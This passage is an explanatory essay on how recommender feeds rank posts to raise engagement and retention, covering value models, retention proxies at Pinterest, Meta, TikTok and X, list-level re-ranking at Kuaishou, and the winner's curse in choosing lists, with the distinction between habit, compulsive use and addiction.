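# Engagement optimisation in recommender systems and the discovery of habit-forming combinations of posts

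## How a feed chooses posts, and what counts as a habit

A recommender system is the software that picks which posts a person sees on a service such as TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, and in what order. Companies tune it to raise measures of engagement and retention. Engagement means recorded actions on posts, such as watching, liking, commenting and sharing. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set time, such as the next day. One claim about these systems is that software instructed only to raise a number can find mixes of posts that hook people, even though nobody at the company chose those mixes or could describe them.

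The claim that feeds discover habit-forming combinations of posts has an engineering part and a psychological part, which need different evidence. It is fairly easy to explain how software could find a combination that nobody chose, and companies have published a good deal about it. Whether these combinations are habit-forming or simply enjoyable depends on what "habit-forming" means, and on facts about users that company logs mostly don't record.

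### One request from start to finish

A feed loads in small batches. When someone opens the app or swipes close to the end of the current batch, the phone requests more posts from the company's servers, which have a fraction of a second to respond. That is too little time to run a large model on every available post. Engineers therefore build a funnel, in which fast, rough models narrow the pool and slower, more accurate ones choose from what remains.

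Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RecFlow*, reported how many videos remain after each stage of a working recommender system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. The system starts with on the order of 100 million videos, and the first stage, retrieval, cuts that to 8,000. One network turns the user's record into a point in a space with many dimensions, another turns each video into a point in the same space, and a fast search returns the videos nearest to the user. Two coarse filters then cut the 8,000 to 3,000 and then to 500. The main ranking model keeps 120, re-ranking keeps 10, and a last step selects six to send to the phone, though the user may well quit before seeing them all.

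Other services use similar funnels. *How Platform Recommenders Work*, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, puts the shortlist on a large platform at about 500 posts, after automated moderation has removed banned material. *Baseline and Incremental*, a paper from Meta by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that the last ranking stage of Instagram's main feed scores a few hundred posts per request.

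Engagement does most of its work in the ranking stage. A set of models predicts what this user would do with each surviving post. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, lists some of the predictions: how long the user will look at the post, whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it, or click the "X" on it. All of them are predictions about behaviour. A formula known as the value model then adds them up:

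score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × (expected seconds watched) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. Changing a weight can reverse the order of two videos even when the videos and the viewer stay the same. Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a like and 12 expected seconds of watching, while video B has a 2% chance and 30 seconds. If a like counts for 100 points and a second for one, A scores 22 and B scores 32, so B goes first. If a like counts for 300, A scores 42 and B scores 36, so A goes first.

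At Instagram, according to Chen and colleagues, an automated procedure tunes these weights in live tests against a few headline metrics. Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform optimises for engagement alone, and that typical value models also penalise material such as low-quality news.

Up to this stage, the system scores each post separately, so if one political story outrages a user, posts about it may fill the top of the feed. Re-ranking scores the whole batch together, which research papers call a list or a slate. Companies do much of this with hand-written rules. TikTok, for example, replaces a top-ranked video that is too similar to its neighbours, such as one that uses the same sound.

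Meta has begun to learn the effects of neighbouring posts from data. In *LIGE-GR*, Srinivas, He and colleagues (2026) built a model for Instagram Reels and Facebook Video that predicts the reaction to each video given the ones before it, in lists of about ten. They kept the rules, but the model can also learn the effects of repetition, saturation and fatigue from the logs. Together with a new method of assembling the list, it raised time spent by 1.14% on Reels and 0.72% on Facebook Video. This is fairly direct evidence from live services that the mix and order of posts affect how long people stay, beyond the appeal of each post. Time spent doesn't measure whether people were glad they stayed longer.

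The funnel is standard but may not last. In *Gryphon-v2*, Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (2026) replaced more than 15 retrieval systems and the ranking stages after them with a single model in a live test at Yandex Music, and active users rose by 1.41%. Kuaishou had already moved about a quarter of its requests to a generative model, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Even with the stages merged, the Yandex model still relies on predicted behaviour, because it orders tracks by a weighted sum of scores.

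### Fitting a model to the log

The model learns to make these predictions from logs. Each time a service shows a post, it records the information it had at that moment and what the user then did. Training finds values for the model's internal settings, called parameters, that make its predictions closely match those recorded actions. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts all the parameters by a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, then repeats this with the next examples.

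Suppose a toy model predicts whether a user will like a video based on whether it is a cooking clip and whether the post just before it was upsetting news. The model has three parameters: a starting level of −2, 0.5 added for cooking, and 0.1 added for following upsetting news. For a cooking clip that follows upsetting news, these sum to −1.4. An S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^−sum), converts the sum into a probability of 0.20, or a 20% chance of a like. If the user likes the clip, the outcome is 1, so the error is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. With a step size of 0.1, each of the three parameters used in the prediction goes up by 0.08, which raises the prediction for the same situation to 24%. If the user scrolls past instead, the error is −0.20, each parameter goes down by 0.02, and the prediction drops to about 19%.

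The larger the mistake, the more the parameters change. *Logistic Regression*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, explains that an example the model already gets right with confidence contributes little to the adjustment. After many millions of adjustments, the parameters are close to the values that best match users' past behaviour.

Engineers can also use the same arithmetic to predict whether a user will go on to the next post, instead of whether they will like the current one. The predicted chance that a user who has reached one post will continue to the next is called the continuation probability. In *SWIM*, Pu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model at Kuaishou on whether users continued at each position in a list, up to the last position each user reached.

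### In what sense a system discovers a combination

Suppose that people linger on cooking clips after seeing upsetting news, and that nobody at the company has noticed. The pattern is still in the logs, and gradient descent raises the parameters that link the two because that reduces the prediction error. (The toy model can only weight each fact separately, while the neural networks in real feeds can also weight the combination.) The next time a list includes an upsetting clip, a cooking clip gets a higher score for the place after it, so the pairing becomes more common. This example is invented, but it shows the usual mechanism.

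A recommender "discovers" a habit-forming combination of posts if its parameters store a statistical regularity in behaviour and its selection step acts on it. Neither step requires a concept of distress, habit or harm. Nobody could have made the choices by hand, because 120 candidate posts can fill six places in about 2.6 trillion ways.

Recommender systems can find categories that nobody supplied, as a well-known case from Netflix shows. In 2006 the company released 100 million film ratings from half a million users and offered a prize for better predictions. Matrix factorisation, the method that came to dominate the contest, describes every film and every user with a short row of numbers and fits those numbers to the ratings alone. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, explains that with enough data the method recovers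 genres, although it has no information about genre and can't name what it has found. The essay also reports that some Netflix users complained that the service seemed to choose thumbnails by race. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask users for their race. The complaint and the reply can both be true, because viewing histories carry enough information for a model to reconstruct something close to race without the company intending it.

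In the same way, a model could contain an unlabelled number that tracks which users have trouble stopping. The method allows this, but whether any deployed model contains such a number is conjecture.

Technology companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but the Knight essay argues that behavioural expertise goes into the interface, while very little human insight about what makes a good recommendation goes into the algorithm. Chen and colleagues' paper is consistent with this. They use "habit" to mean the rate at which a viewer has liked or shared posts in the past. They found that Instagram's predicted chance of a like had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past like rate, so a good part of the prediction reflects the viewer rather than the post. The finding is useful for ranking, but it doesn't involve the cue, routine or lack of deliberation that a psychologist would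 look for in a habit.

People decide which actions to log, which ones to predict, which headline metrics guide the weights and which rules override the score, even though nobody chooses the mix of posts itself. A company that targets time spent, for example, sets the standard that sequences of videos must meet without picking any particular sequence.

A model gets feedback only on what users saw, so a combination that never comes up, or has nothing similar in the logs, is hard to learn about. Li and colleagues recorded 82 million videos in Kuaishou's funnel over 37 days, for a sample of 42,000 users, and nearly nine in ten of those videos were never shown. The predictions are also weak for any one person. According to the Knight essay, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. These systems find tendencies across many users, and a sequence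 that holds many people's attention may have no effect on someone else.

### Habit, compulsive use and addiction

"Hooked" can refer to at least three conditions. A habit is behaviour that has been repeated until a cue triggers it with little deliberation. It can be good, bad or neither. Compulsive use continues even though the person wants to stop or cut down. Addiction is a stronger term, which clinicians associate with a cluster of symptoms. *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), Nature Asia's press summary of a study by the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, lists difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal symptoms, and continued use despite harm or the risk of it. Compulsive use alone involves only some of these symptoms.

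In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish habit from addiction. Anderson told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that nearly 20% of the study's participants felt addicted to Instagram, but fewer than 2.5% met the criteria for being at risk of addiction.

One imaginary user opens the app with her morning coffee, reads the news for five minutes and closes it. She does this almost without deciding to and doesn't want to change. A second means to watch for ten minutes after dinner, watches for ninety, regrets it, and does the same the next evening. A third sleeps four hours a night because of the app, has lost a job over it, and becomes agitated without his phone.

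| User | Habit | Compulsive use | Addiction | Back the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning news check | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Overruns every evening and regrets it | Probably | Yes | Not on these facts alone | Yes |
| Work and sleep collapse | Probably | Yes, if he wants to stop | Plausible, but a clinician has to judge | Yes |

A retention metric records the last column, which is the same for all three users. Measuring over a longer period doesn't separate them either. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions of a system, on the video app Kwai in Brazil. The new version raised the number of users who were still active on the seventh day by 0.19%. Each of our three users would count once in that total, and the company can't tell from the figure which kind it gained. If the third user deleted the app to save his marriage, he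 would count as one lost user, just like someone who got bored.

Time spent is a slightly better measure because it distinguishes five minutes of use from ninety, but it doesn't show whether someone regretted those ninety minutes or had planned and enjoyed them. Anderson and Wood's participants used Instagram for between zero and 74 hours a week. Ahene reports in *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media, Study Finds* that more frequent use was associated with stronger habits but did not by itself determine the risk of addiction.

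According to Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll*, the two psychologists told their participants apart by asking them about withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and how "mindless" their use was. Meta's published list of predictions includes nothing comparable. The closest is the chance that a user clicks the "X", but that applies to a single post, and users have no button to report that they wish they had gone to bed an hour ago.

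## Turning return visits and quitting into training targets

For the companies that run feeds, engagement is mostly a means to an end. Their executives care most about how many people keep coming back, according to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), an essay from the Integrity Institute, a professional body for people who work on safety at such companies. Most listed platforms publish only one non-financial figure with their quarterly results, the number of active users. Cunningham thinks executives would generally give up a lot of engagement for more daily active users, the people who open the app on a given day. That figure grows when new people join and when existing users return more often.

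TikTok's engineers set out the same priority in "TikTok Algo 101", an internal document that explained the algorithm to non-technical staff. According to Ben Smith's 2021 New York Times column, *How TikTok reads your mind*, the document listed more daily active users as the ultimate goal, and retention and time spent as the two measures to optimise to achieve it.

### One return, 150 videos

The direct approach would be to estimate how much each post raises the chance that a user comes back, and rank posts by that estimate. Cunningham calls this increase the post's retentiveness and points out that nobody can observe it.

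A return visit is much harder to credit to particular posts than a like, which belongs to one post. If a woman watches 150 videos on Monday evening and opens the app again on Tuesday, any of those videos might have contributed to her return, or perhaps none did. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the image-sharing service Pinterest, lists other influences on whether people come back, including notifications, the design of the app and a change in what the user is looking for.

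The effect of one video is also tiny compared with the random variation in whether users return. Suppose 80% of users would return the next day anyway, and one very good video raises this to 80.1%. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, an experiment would need about 2.6 million people who saw the video and another 2.6 million who didn't to detect the difference reliably. No service could do that for each of 100 million videos, and the result would still be an average over all viewers.

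Return visits also take longer to measure. A service knows within seconds whether someone liked a post, but has to wait a week to learn whether they were active on the seventh day. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), also from Pinterest, add in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that users' interests change over time, so a stand-in for retention that once worked can stop tracking it.

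Companies usually train on a proxy for retention, a signal that arrives quickly and tends to rise and fall with it. Some instead use reinforcement learning to train on return visits themselves, and others predict when a user will leave.

### Why engagement became the proxy

Cunningham supports using engagement as a proxy for retention with experiments that compare feeds ranked by predicted engagement with chronological feeds. The group with ranked feeds typically has 1% to 9% more daily active users in the long run and spends 10% to 99% more time on the service. If ranking by engagement brings more people back, then posts with high predicted engagement must on average do more for retention, even though the effect of any single post can't be observed.

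The public evidence for those ranges is limited. Cunningham cites a 2018 Facebook experiment in which a mostly chronological feed had cut time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling. In three-month tests in 2020, a chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Neither set of results included daily active users, so the 1% to 9% range seems to come from Cunningham's knowledge of unpublished tests.

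Engagement is also a predictably flawed proxy because it measures how appealing a post looks at first, and clickbait looks appealing but then disappoints. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. Facebook demoted headlines that exaggerate or withhold information, and its experiments showed that this kind of demotion usually raised retention too.

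By contrast, Cunningham reports that abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics often raise both engagement and retention, and that companies often lose some retention when they demote them. Using a better proxy for retention will therefore remove posts that disappoint people, but there is no reason to expect it to remove everything harmful.

An appendix to the essay works out how much weight each signal should get if retention is the goal. With two signals, predicted engagement and some measure of quality, and under the assumption that all the scores follow a joint bell curve, the best guess at a post's retentiveness is

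[(ρₑ − γρ_q) × engagement + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × quality] / (1 − γ²)

Here ρₑ and ρ_q are the correlations of engagement and quality with retentiveness, and γ is the correlation between engagement and quality. Suppose ρₑ is 0.3 and ρ_q is 0.2. If engagement and quality were uncorrelated, their weights would be 0.3 and 0.2. If more engaging posts tend to be worse, with γ at −0.3, the weights become about 0.40 and 0.32. Quality now counts for more relative to engagement, because ranking by engagement alone would promote bad posts. A company has to infer ρₑ and ρ_q from experiments with different rankings, because it can't read them directly from its logs.

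### The weights that are public

TikTok's document gave a simplified version of its own score:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

This is the same weighted sum that Meta uses, where V is the weight on each outcome and E is an expected amount of viewing. Smith's column did not give the values of the weights.

The engineers knew that such a sum ignores how one video affects the value of another. Someone who keeps getting the same kind of video becomes bored and closes the app, so the videos are worth less together than their separate scores suggest. Videos by a creator whose jokes refer to earlier videos can be worth more together, because each one makes the next more enjoyable. The document proposed adding terms to the score, such as a penalty for a tag that the viewer had already seen that day. Outside the score, it mentioned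 spreading similar videos out and "forced recommendation", which apparently meant placing a video in the feed regardless of its score. So by 2021 TikTok was already managing the sequence of videos as well as each single video, at least partly through hand-written terms.

X has published much more about its feed than TikTok or Meta. Meta's public description of Facebook's feed lists predictions without their weights, whereas X added its working weights to the public code for its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. According to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), copying a post's link counts for 40 times as much as a like.

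That ratio can mislead because X multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of the action, as the blog guide *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains. A large weight on a rare action may therefore add little to a post's score. With weights of 0.5 for a like and 20 for a copied link, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link gets 0.05 points from the like and 0.02 from the link.

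The numbers also change often. Mick, an X user who reads every release of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like had risen to 0.708 points by December, which made a copied link worth about 28 likes. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 points in August to 55.72, but because each like counted for more, the penalty had fallen from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79.

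X has greatly reduced the weight it gives replies since 2023, when the company, then called Twitter, first released a ranking formula. In that formula, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, so one reply equalled 54 likes. In August 2026, one reply equalled ten likes. People have learned to write posts designed to attract replies. Mick reports that X now labels these posts and has written code to ignore their predicted replies, though one switch is missing from the public version and the rule may not be live.

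The weights these readers discuss are for actions on a post or its author, and none is for coming back the next day. Retention could still affect how the weights are set. Instagram tunes its weights in live tests against headline metrics, and X may do something similar, but X's published numbers don't show how the company chose them.

### From barely active to regular

Pinterest looked for better proxies by working backwards from people who had become regular users. Wang and colleagues start with users who were active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before a chosen "pivot" day. If a user is then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, the pivot day counts as the start of a change. About 4% of these users make that change, and Wang and colleagues look for what they did differently on the pivot day.

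The team begins with 174 measures of activity, such as saves, clicks and searches, and combines them into about 1,000 candidates. Someone who sees more posts does more of everything, so the team divides each count by the number of posts the person saw, then subtracts that person's own median rate over the previous two weeks. A user who normally saves 2 posts in 100 and saves 6 in 100 on the pivot day scores +0.04 for saving.

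A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then uses these measures to predict who will become regular. Given one person who did and one who didn't, it ranks them correctly 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pivot day therefore gives some information about the following weeks but leaves most of the outcome unexplained.

Correcting for exposure reversed several results. Clicking through to websites and exploring many topics superficially looked like good signs when the team compared each count with the user's own past counts, but became bad signs when it measured them per post seen. Saving posts, exploring several topics in depth, and following a chain from one post to the next stayed positive under both methods. In such a chain, which Pinterest's engineers call a "rabbit hole", the user opens a post, then opens one of the related posts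 beneath it, and so on.

Deeper actions also went with longer sessions. The team treated a session as a series of states, each combining a place in the app with an action, and used the logs to work out how often people moved from each state to every other state or left. From these rates it calculated the expected number of further feed views before the session ended. This was 4.45 for someone simply on the home feed and 7.80 for someone who had just opened and saved a post there. If the chance of continuing were the same at every step, these averages would correspond to chances of about 82% and 89%. After sessions of more than 20 minutes, the median user came back about 2.7 hours sooner than after shorter ones.

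These findings are correlational, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has just decided to redo the kitchen will save posts, browse for a long time and return the next day, however the posts are ranked. Comparing people with their own past removes lasting differences between them, but the kitchen project is new on the pivot day, so the method can't separate its effect from that of the posts. Leading someone without such a project through the same chain might have no effect.

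### Credit for what happens later

The screening supplies candidates, and Pinterest turns the most promising into training targets, which it calls rewards. The rabbit-hole reward credits a post for what the user does on the posts after it:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the user's action on the next post, r₂ the value of the action on the one after that, and so on to the end of the session. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the γ in Cunningham's formula), reduces the credit for later actions. Saves, downloads and screenshots earn points, but opening another post does not. If γ is 0.9 and each save is worth one point, a post that leads to saves at the second and fifth steps earns 0.90 + 0.66 = 1.56.

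With this target, the label on one post depends on the posts that follow. A model can learn to favour a picture that few people save if its viewers tend to save many of the posts that come after it. That is a step towards discovering sequences, although the model still scores one post at a time.

Pinterest also uses a negative reward for posts that people open and abandon almost at once. It first set the cut-off at one second for everybody. The overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were falling among less active users. The team halved the cut-off for them and retuned the penalty's weight, after which the trend in active users turned positive for both groups. The problem had not shown up in the offline analysis or in the average over all users.

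A further change doubles the training weight of examples in which someone responded to a post unlike anything in their known interests.

In most cases the new predictions are added to the usual weighted sum. Pinterest picks weights that raise measures related to retention while holding immediate engagement steady. It tested the rewards on the home feed with 1.5% of traffic at a time, for three to four weeks. The rabbit-hole reward for downloads and screenshots raised total time by 0.10% and "successful sessions" by 0.36%. A session counts as successful if it includes at least one action such as a save, a search or a click. Wang and colleagues also report that rewarding deeper sessions raised weekly active users by 0.1%. The revised penalty for abandoned posts raised time spent by 0.35%. Pinterest now also uses such rewards in search, related posts and notifications.

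Pinterest assigned users to the versions at random, so it can credit these gains to the new targets. The tests don't show that the gains happened the way the team proposes, with deeper actions lengthening sessions and longer sessions bringing people back sooner. The new rewards changed which posts people saw, and that could have raised return visits in some other way.

### A return to one particular post

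Credit is easier to assign when people come back to something specific. Jiang and colleagues relied on Pinterest users saving posts to their own collections. If someone saves a ramen recipe and taps on it in their collection four days later, the team attributes that tap to the recipe. The label covers taps up to six days after the save, and also counts users who only scroll past the saved post on the same day. Taps over that period amount to about 9% of saves, which is sparse but gives the model far more to learn from than one return per user.

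The ranking model then predicts the chance that a user will both save a post and revisit it, and this prediction has 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save in the score. From April to June 2025, Pinterest tested the change on its related-posts page, with about 12 million users in each group. Active users rose by 0.1% and total time by 0.39%.

The new target also changed what people saved. Saves rose most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and fell for finance, health and quotations. Jiang and colleagues describe no decision to favour architecture over health. The shift followed from the label, because people often save health posts but seldom return to them, whereas they seldom save architecture posts but often return to them. This is a measured case of a retention target changing the mix of content that people respond to in a working service without anyone specifying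 the new mix, though it doesn't show that people found the new mix harder to stop viewing.

The underlying data have the same weakness as the pivot-day study. People who revisited a saved post sooner were more active over the following month, but Jiang and colleagues warn that active people may simply come back sooner. The most active users also save the most, so the model learns mainly from them.

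### Asking people whether they will return

Meta took a more direct approach in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), asking users straight after a video to rate on a five-point scale how likely they were to come back to the app for more of the same kind. It collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. It instead asked other users whether the video had been worth their time.

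The team then tried to predict who would return the next day. A model using the usual data on behaviour was right 78% of the time. Adding people's stated intention to return raised this to 83%, while adding their answer about worth left it at 78%, even though the two answers had a correlation of 0.63.

That gives a company good reason to train on the first question, but the result is less reassuring for users, who can fully expect to return to something they don't consider worth their time. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier research showing that people may return out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict return visits will tend to drop the ones that could reveal this.

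Meta couldn't ask every user the question about every video, so it trained a model to predict the answer. A video gets a fixed boost in the ranking if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%. Below 38%, it gets a penalty that grows as the chance falls, and in between its score stays the same. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the gain. Reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%, so the change did much more to remove unwelcome videos than to bring people back. Bakhshi and colleagues note that they tested only this short period, and that a question about a single video misses the effect of a sequence.

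### More videos in the same time

Companies, including Pinterest, often treat a longer session as a sign that people will return. Session length can be measured in videos or in minutes, and an experiment at the Russian social network VK separated the two.

Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Exponential—Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, replaced the part of VK's short-video ranking system that predicts how long someone will watch. Their model predicts how likely each viewing time is, while simpler models predict a single number. Suppose half the viewers skip a video after one second and the other half watch for 59. The average is 30 seconds, the same as for a video that everybody watches for 30, so the average doesn't distinguish the two videos. The new model first estimates the chance of a quick skip, then adds several bell curves for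 partial views, full views and replays.

VK gave the new model 5% of its traffic for a month and compared it with another 5% on the old one. It then swapped the groups for two weeks and found consistent effects, so novelty or the season is less likely to explain them.

| Measure | Change with the new model |
|---|---|
| Videos per session | +9.26% (from 28.52 to 31.16) |
| Skips within three seconds | −6.23% |
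| Total viewing time | −0.03% |
| Likes | +0.10% |
| Dislikes | −8.34% |
| Shares | +14.59% |

People got through more videos per session and skipped and disliked fewer of them, but spent no more time watching. Gulevskaia and colleagues conclude that the gains came from better-chosen videos rather than more consumption. The drop in skips and dislikes supports this conclusion, although likes barely changed.

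If the number of sessions stayed the same, the average viewing time per video must have fallen by about 8.5%. Alternatively, people may have opened the app less often and watched more videos each time. The published results don't include the number of sessions or the share of users who came back. A company that used videos per session as its proxy for retention would have recorded a 9% gain without knowing whether more people had returned.

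## Searching for the list of posts that delays quitting

The training targets described so far all produce a score for a single post. Even Pinterest's rabbit-hole reward, which is based on what people do after seeing a picture, is credited to that one picture. But whether people leave a feed can depend on the posts they have just seen as well as the one in front of them. Re-ranking can take this into account because it compares whole lists of posts.

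### Why separate scores miss combinations

TikTok's engineers knew by 2021 that scoring each video separately does not account for how one video affects the value of the next. If three clips by similar comedians each have a score of 10, sorting by score puts all three at the top, even though the third is worth less to someone who has just watched the other two.

Scoring every possible list would solve this, but there are far too many. With 60 candidates and six places, any of 60 posts can go first, any of the remaining 59 can go second, and so on:

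60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55 ≈ 36 billion

At a million lists a second, scoring them all would take ten hours, and the servers have a fraction of a second.

Companies therefore divide the work between two kinds of model. Generators propose a small number of lists, and an evaluator estimates how much engagement each list would produce. The system sends the list with the highest estimate to the phone. When Pu and colleagues tested SWIM, their evaluator at Kuaishou, the generators proposed about 70 lists per request, or roughly one in every 500 million possible lists.

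The evaluator can only choose from the lists that the generators propose, so the result can't be better than the best of those lists, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashEvaluator*. The generators therefore need to produce lists that are good and different from one another. In *Comprehensive List Generation for Multi-Generator Reranking*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined three types of generator. One scores each post separately and sorts the posts by score, one fills the places in order, taking into account the posts already chosen, and one arranges the whole list at once.

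They tested this on search logs from Avito, a classified-ads site, with five ads in each list. They measured accuracy roughly as how often a system ranks a clicked ad above an unclicked one. An existing method that shuffles the output of a single generator scored 71.80% with three lists and 71.85% with 20. Three different generators, with one list each, scored 72.25%. Adding a fourth, trained both to match users' preferences and to differ from the other three, raised this to 72.97%. Variety among the lists mattered more than their number. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *GoalRank* that the gains from adding more generators soon level off.

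### What a list is worth

SWIM scores a list by adding up the expected reward from each post, after multiplying it by the chance that the user gets that far:

V = r₁ + q₁r₂ + q₁q₂r₃ + …

Here r is the expected reward from a post if the user reaches it, in points for watching, liking and so on, and q is the probability that the user continues after it. Both depend on the earlier posts. A post that nobody reaches adds nothing to V, however high its r.

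This example uses invented numbers to compare two lists of three posts. The posts in the first list are strong but similar, and each is worth 10 points. After the first post, 70% of users continue, but only 50% continue after the second because they have had enough of the same thing. The other list has a different, weaker post in the middle, worth 6 points, and 90% of users continue at each step.

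| List | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|
| Three similar strong posts | 10 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 | 20.5 |
| Mixed list | 10 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 | 23.5 |

The mixed list does better, even though its posts are worth 26 points in total rather than 30, because 81% of users reach the third post instead of 35%. A system that filled the list one place at a time would miss the mixed list, because it would choose another 10-point post over the 6-point post for second place.

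With the same continuation probabilities, the mixed list would still score higher with a much weaker middle post, as long as that post was worth more than about 2.7 points. Under this formula, a post that few people enjoy much can be worth including because it keeps them around for the next one.

The value of the list is especially sensitive to the first continuation probability. To see why, group the terms that contain q₁:

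V = r₁ + q₁ × (r₂ + q₂r₃ + q₂q₃r₄ + …)

The bracket is the value of the rest of the list to someone who has reached the second post. It doesn't contain q₁, so it is also the derivative of V with respect to q₁, the rate at which V rises as q₁ rises. For the three similar posts, the bracket is 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, so raising q₁ from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 1.5 points. Raising q₂ by the same amount adds only 0.7 points, because only 70% of users reach the second post and only one post remains after it.

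For any position j, the derivative is the chance of reaching post j multiplied by the value of everything after it:

dV/dqⱼ = (q₁q₂…qⱼ₋₁) × (rⱼ₊₁ + qⱼ₊₁rⱼ₊₂ + …)

In a list of six posts worth 10 points each, with a continuation probability of 0.9 throughout, this comes to about 41 for q₁ and 6.6 for q₅. In any list, cutting one q by a tenth removes a tenth of the value expected after that point. That value shrinks as the user moves down the list, because five posts remain after the first and only one remains after the fifth.

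Pu and colleagues show that, by the same arithmetic, an error in one continuation probability affects the estimated value of every later post, so the evaluator's accuracy matters most for the first few posts.

SWIM's score also doesn't penalise a list whose sixth and last post drives people out of the app. During training, the model learns q₆, the chance that someone who has reached the sixth post goes on to the next batch. But the formula that ranks the lists leaves out q₆, because no reward in the current list comes after the sixth post. SWIM uses the earlier part of the session to make its predictions, but it doesn't add up the value of later batches, which systems that learn across sessions try to do.

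### Where gradient descent acts

SWIM uses gradient descent only to fit the predicted continuation probabilities and rewards to the log, not to find the list that keeps people watching. The fitting excludes posts after the exit point because nobody knows what the user would have done with them.

After training, the system computes V for each of the 70 lists and chooses the list with the largest value. This step uses no gradient and changes no parameters. It introduces the pressure towards longer viewing, because higher continuation probabilities raise V. Training by itself rewards the model equally for correctly predicting that someone will leave or stay.

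Some newer designs also use gradients to train the generator on the evaluator's scores. *Reasoning While Recommending* (2026) first fits an evaluator to past behaviour, then uses reinforcement learning to make the generator produce higher-scoring lists. *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026) first trains a generator to imitate the lists in the log, then gives it pools of lists and trains it to favour the ones the evaluator scores highest. Yan and Li have tested this only on existing data.

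GoalRank trains a large generator on an evaluator's scores, and the generator then produces the final list without an evaluator when serving requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that a large enough generator can come closer to the ideal choice than any fixed set of small generators with an evaluator, and they report improvements in live tests. In a system like this, gradient descent does shape the list itself. It may also be harder to tell why the system chose a particular list, because the generator needn't produce continuation probabilities like those SWIM's engineers can look up behind each score.

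### The winning list is probably overrated

The highest of many estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two lists are both worth 20 points, and the evaluator randomly gives each a score of 19 or 21. At least one of them gets 21 in three cases out of four, so the winning score averages 20.5, half a point too high.

The more candidate lists there are, the more the winner's score is exaggerated. If 70 lists were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score would be about 2.4 points too high on average. Real lists share many posts, so their errors are correlated and the exaggeration is probably smaller.

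Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that it can affect even very accurate models, because the search for a maximum exploits any remaining errors.

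In a feed, the system therefore chooses some lists because the evaluator wrongly predicts that people will stay. The problem is likely to be worst for unusual combinations. *From Local Indices to Global Identifiers* (2026) notes that past logs can only help evaluate lists that users saw. Feng and colleagues warn that if the evaluator's scores also train the generator, the evaluator's errors can spread to the generator. To limit this, GoalRank trains on groups of lists with large differences in score, so that an error is less likely to reverse their order.

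Live use corrects some of these mistakes. If an overrated list makes people leave, the system logs their exits, and later training should lower its estimate for that list. The system rarely corrects its estimate for an underrated list because it seldom shows that list. Yang and colleagues' system partly compensates by occasionally picking one of the proposed lists at random.

The evaluator's own scores are therefore poor evidence that its choices work. Researchers in other fields often rely on such evidence anyway. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers on data-driven decisions, and all but two used a model's predictions to estimate the benefit of the decisions. A/B tests avoid the problem by comparing what users actually do.

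### Three models of when people leave

Three recent evaluators differ mainly in how they estimate exits. *From Generation to Consumption* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes CAVE, an evaluator from Kuaishou that splits the exit probability into two parts. One depends on the user's interest in the posts so far. The other represents outside causes, such as a bus arriving, and follows a Weibull distribution, which statisticians often use to model the time until an event. The team fits this distribution to the exits of all users together.

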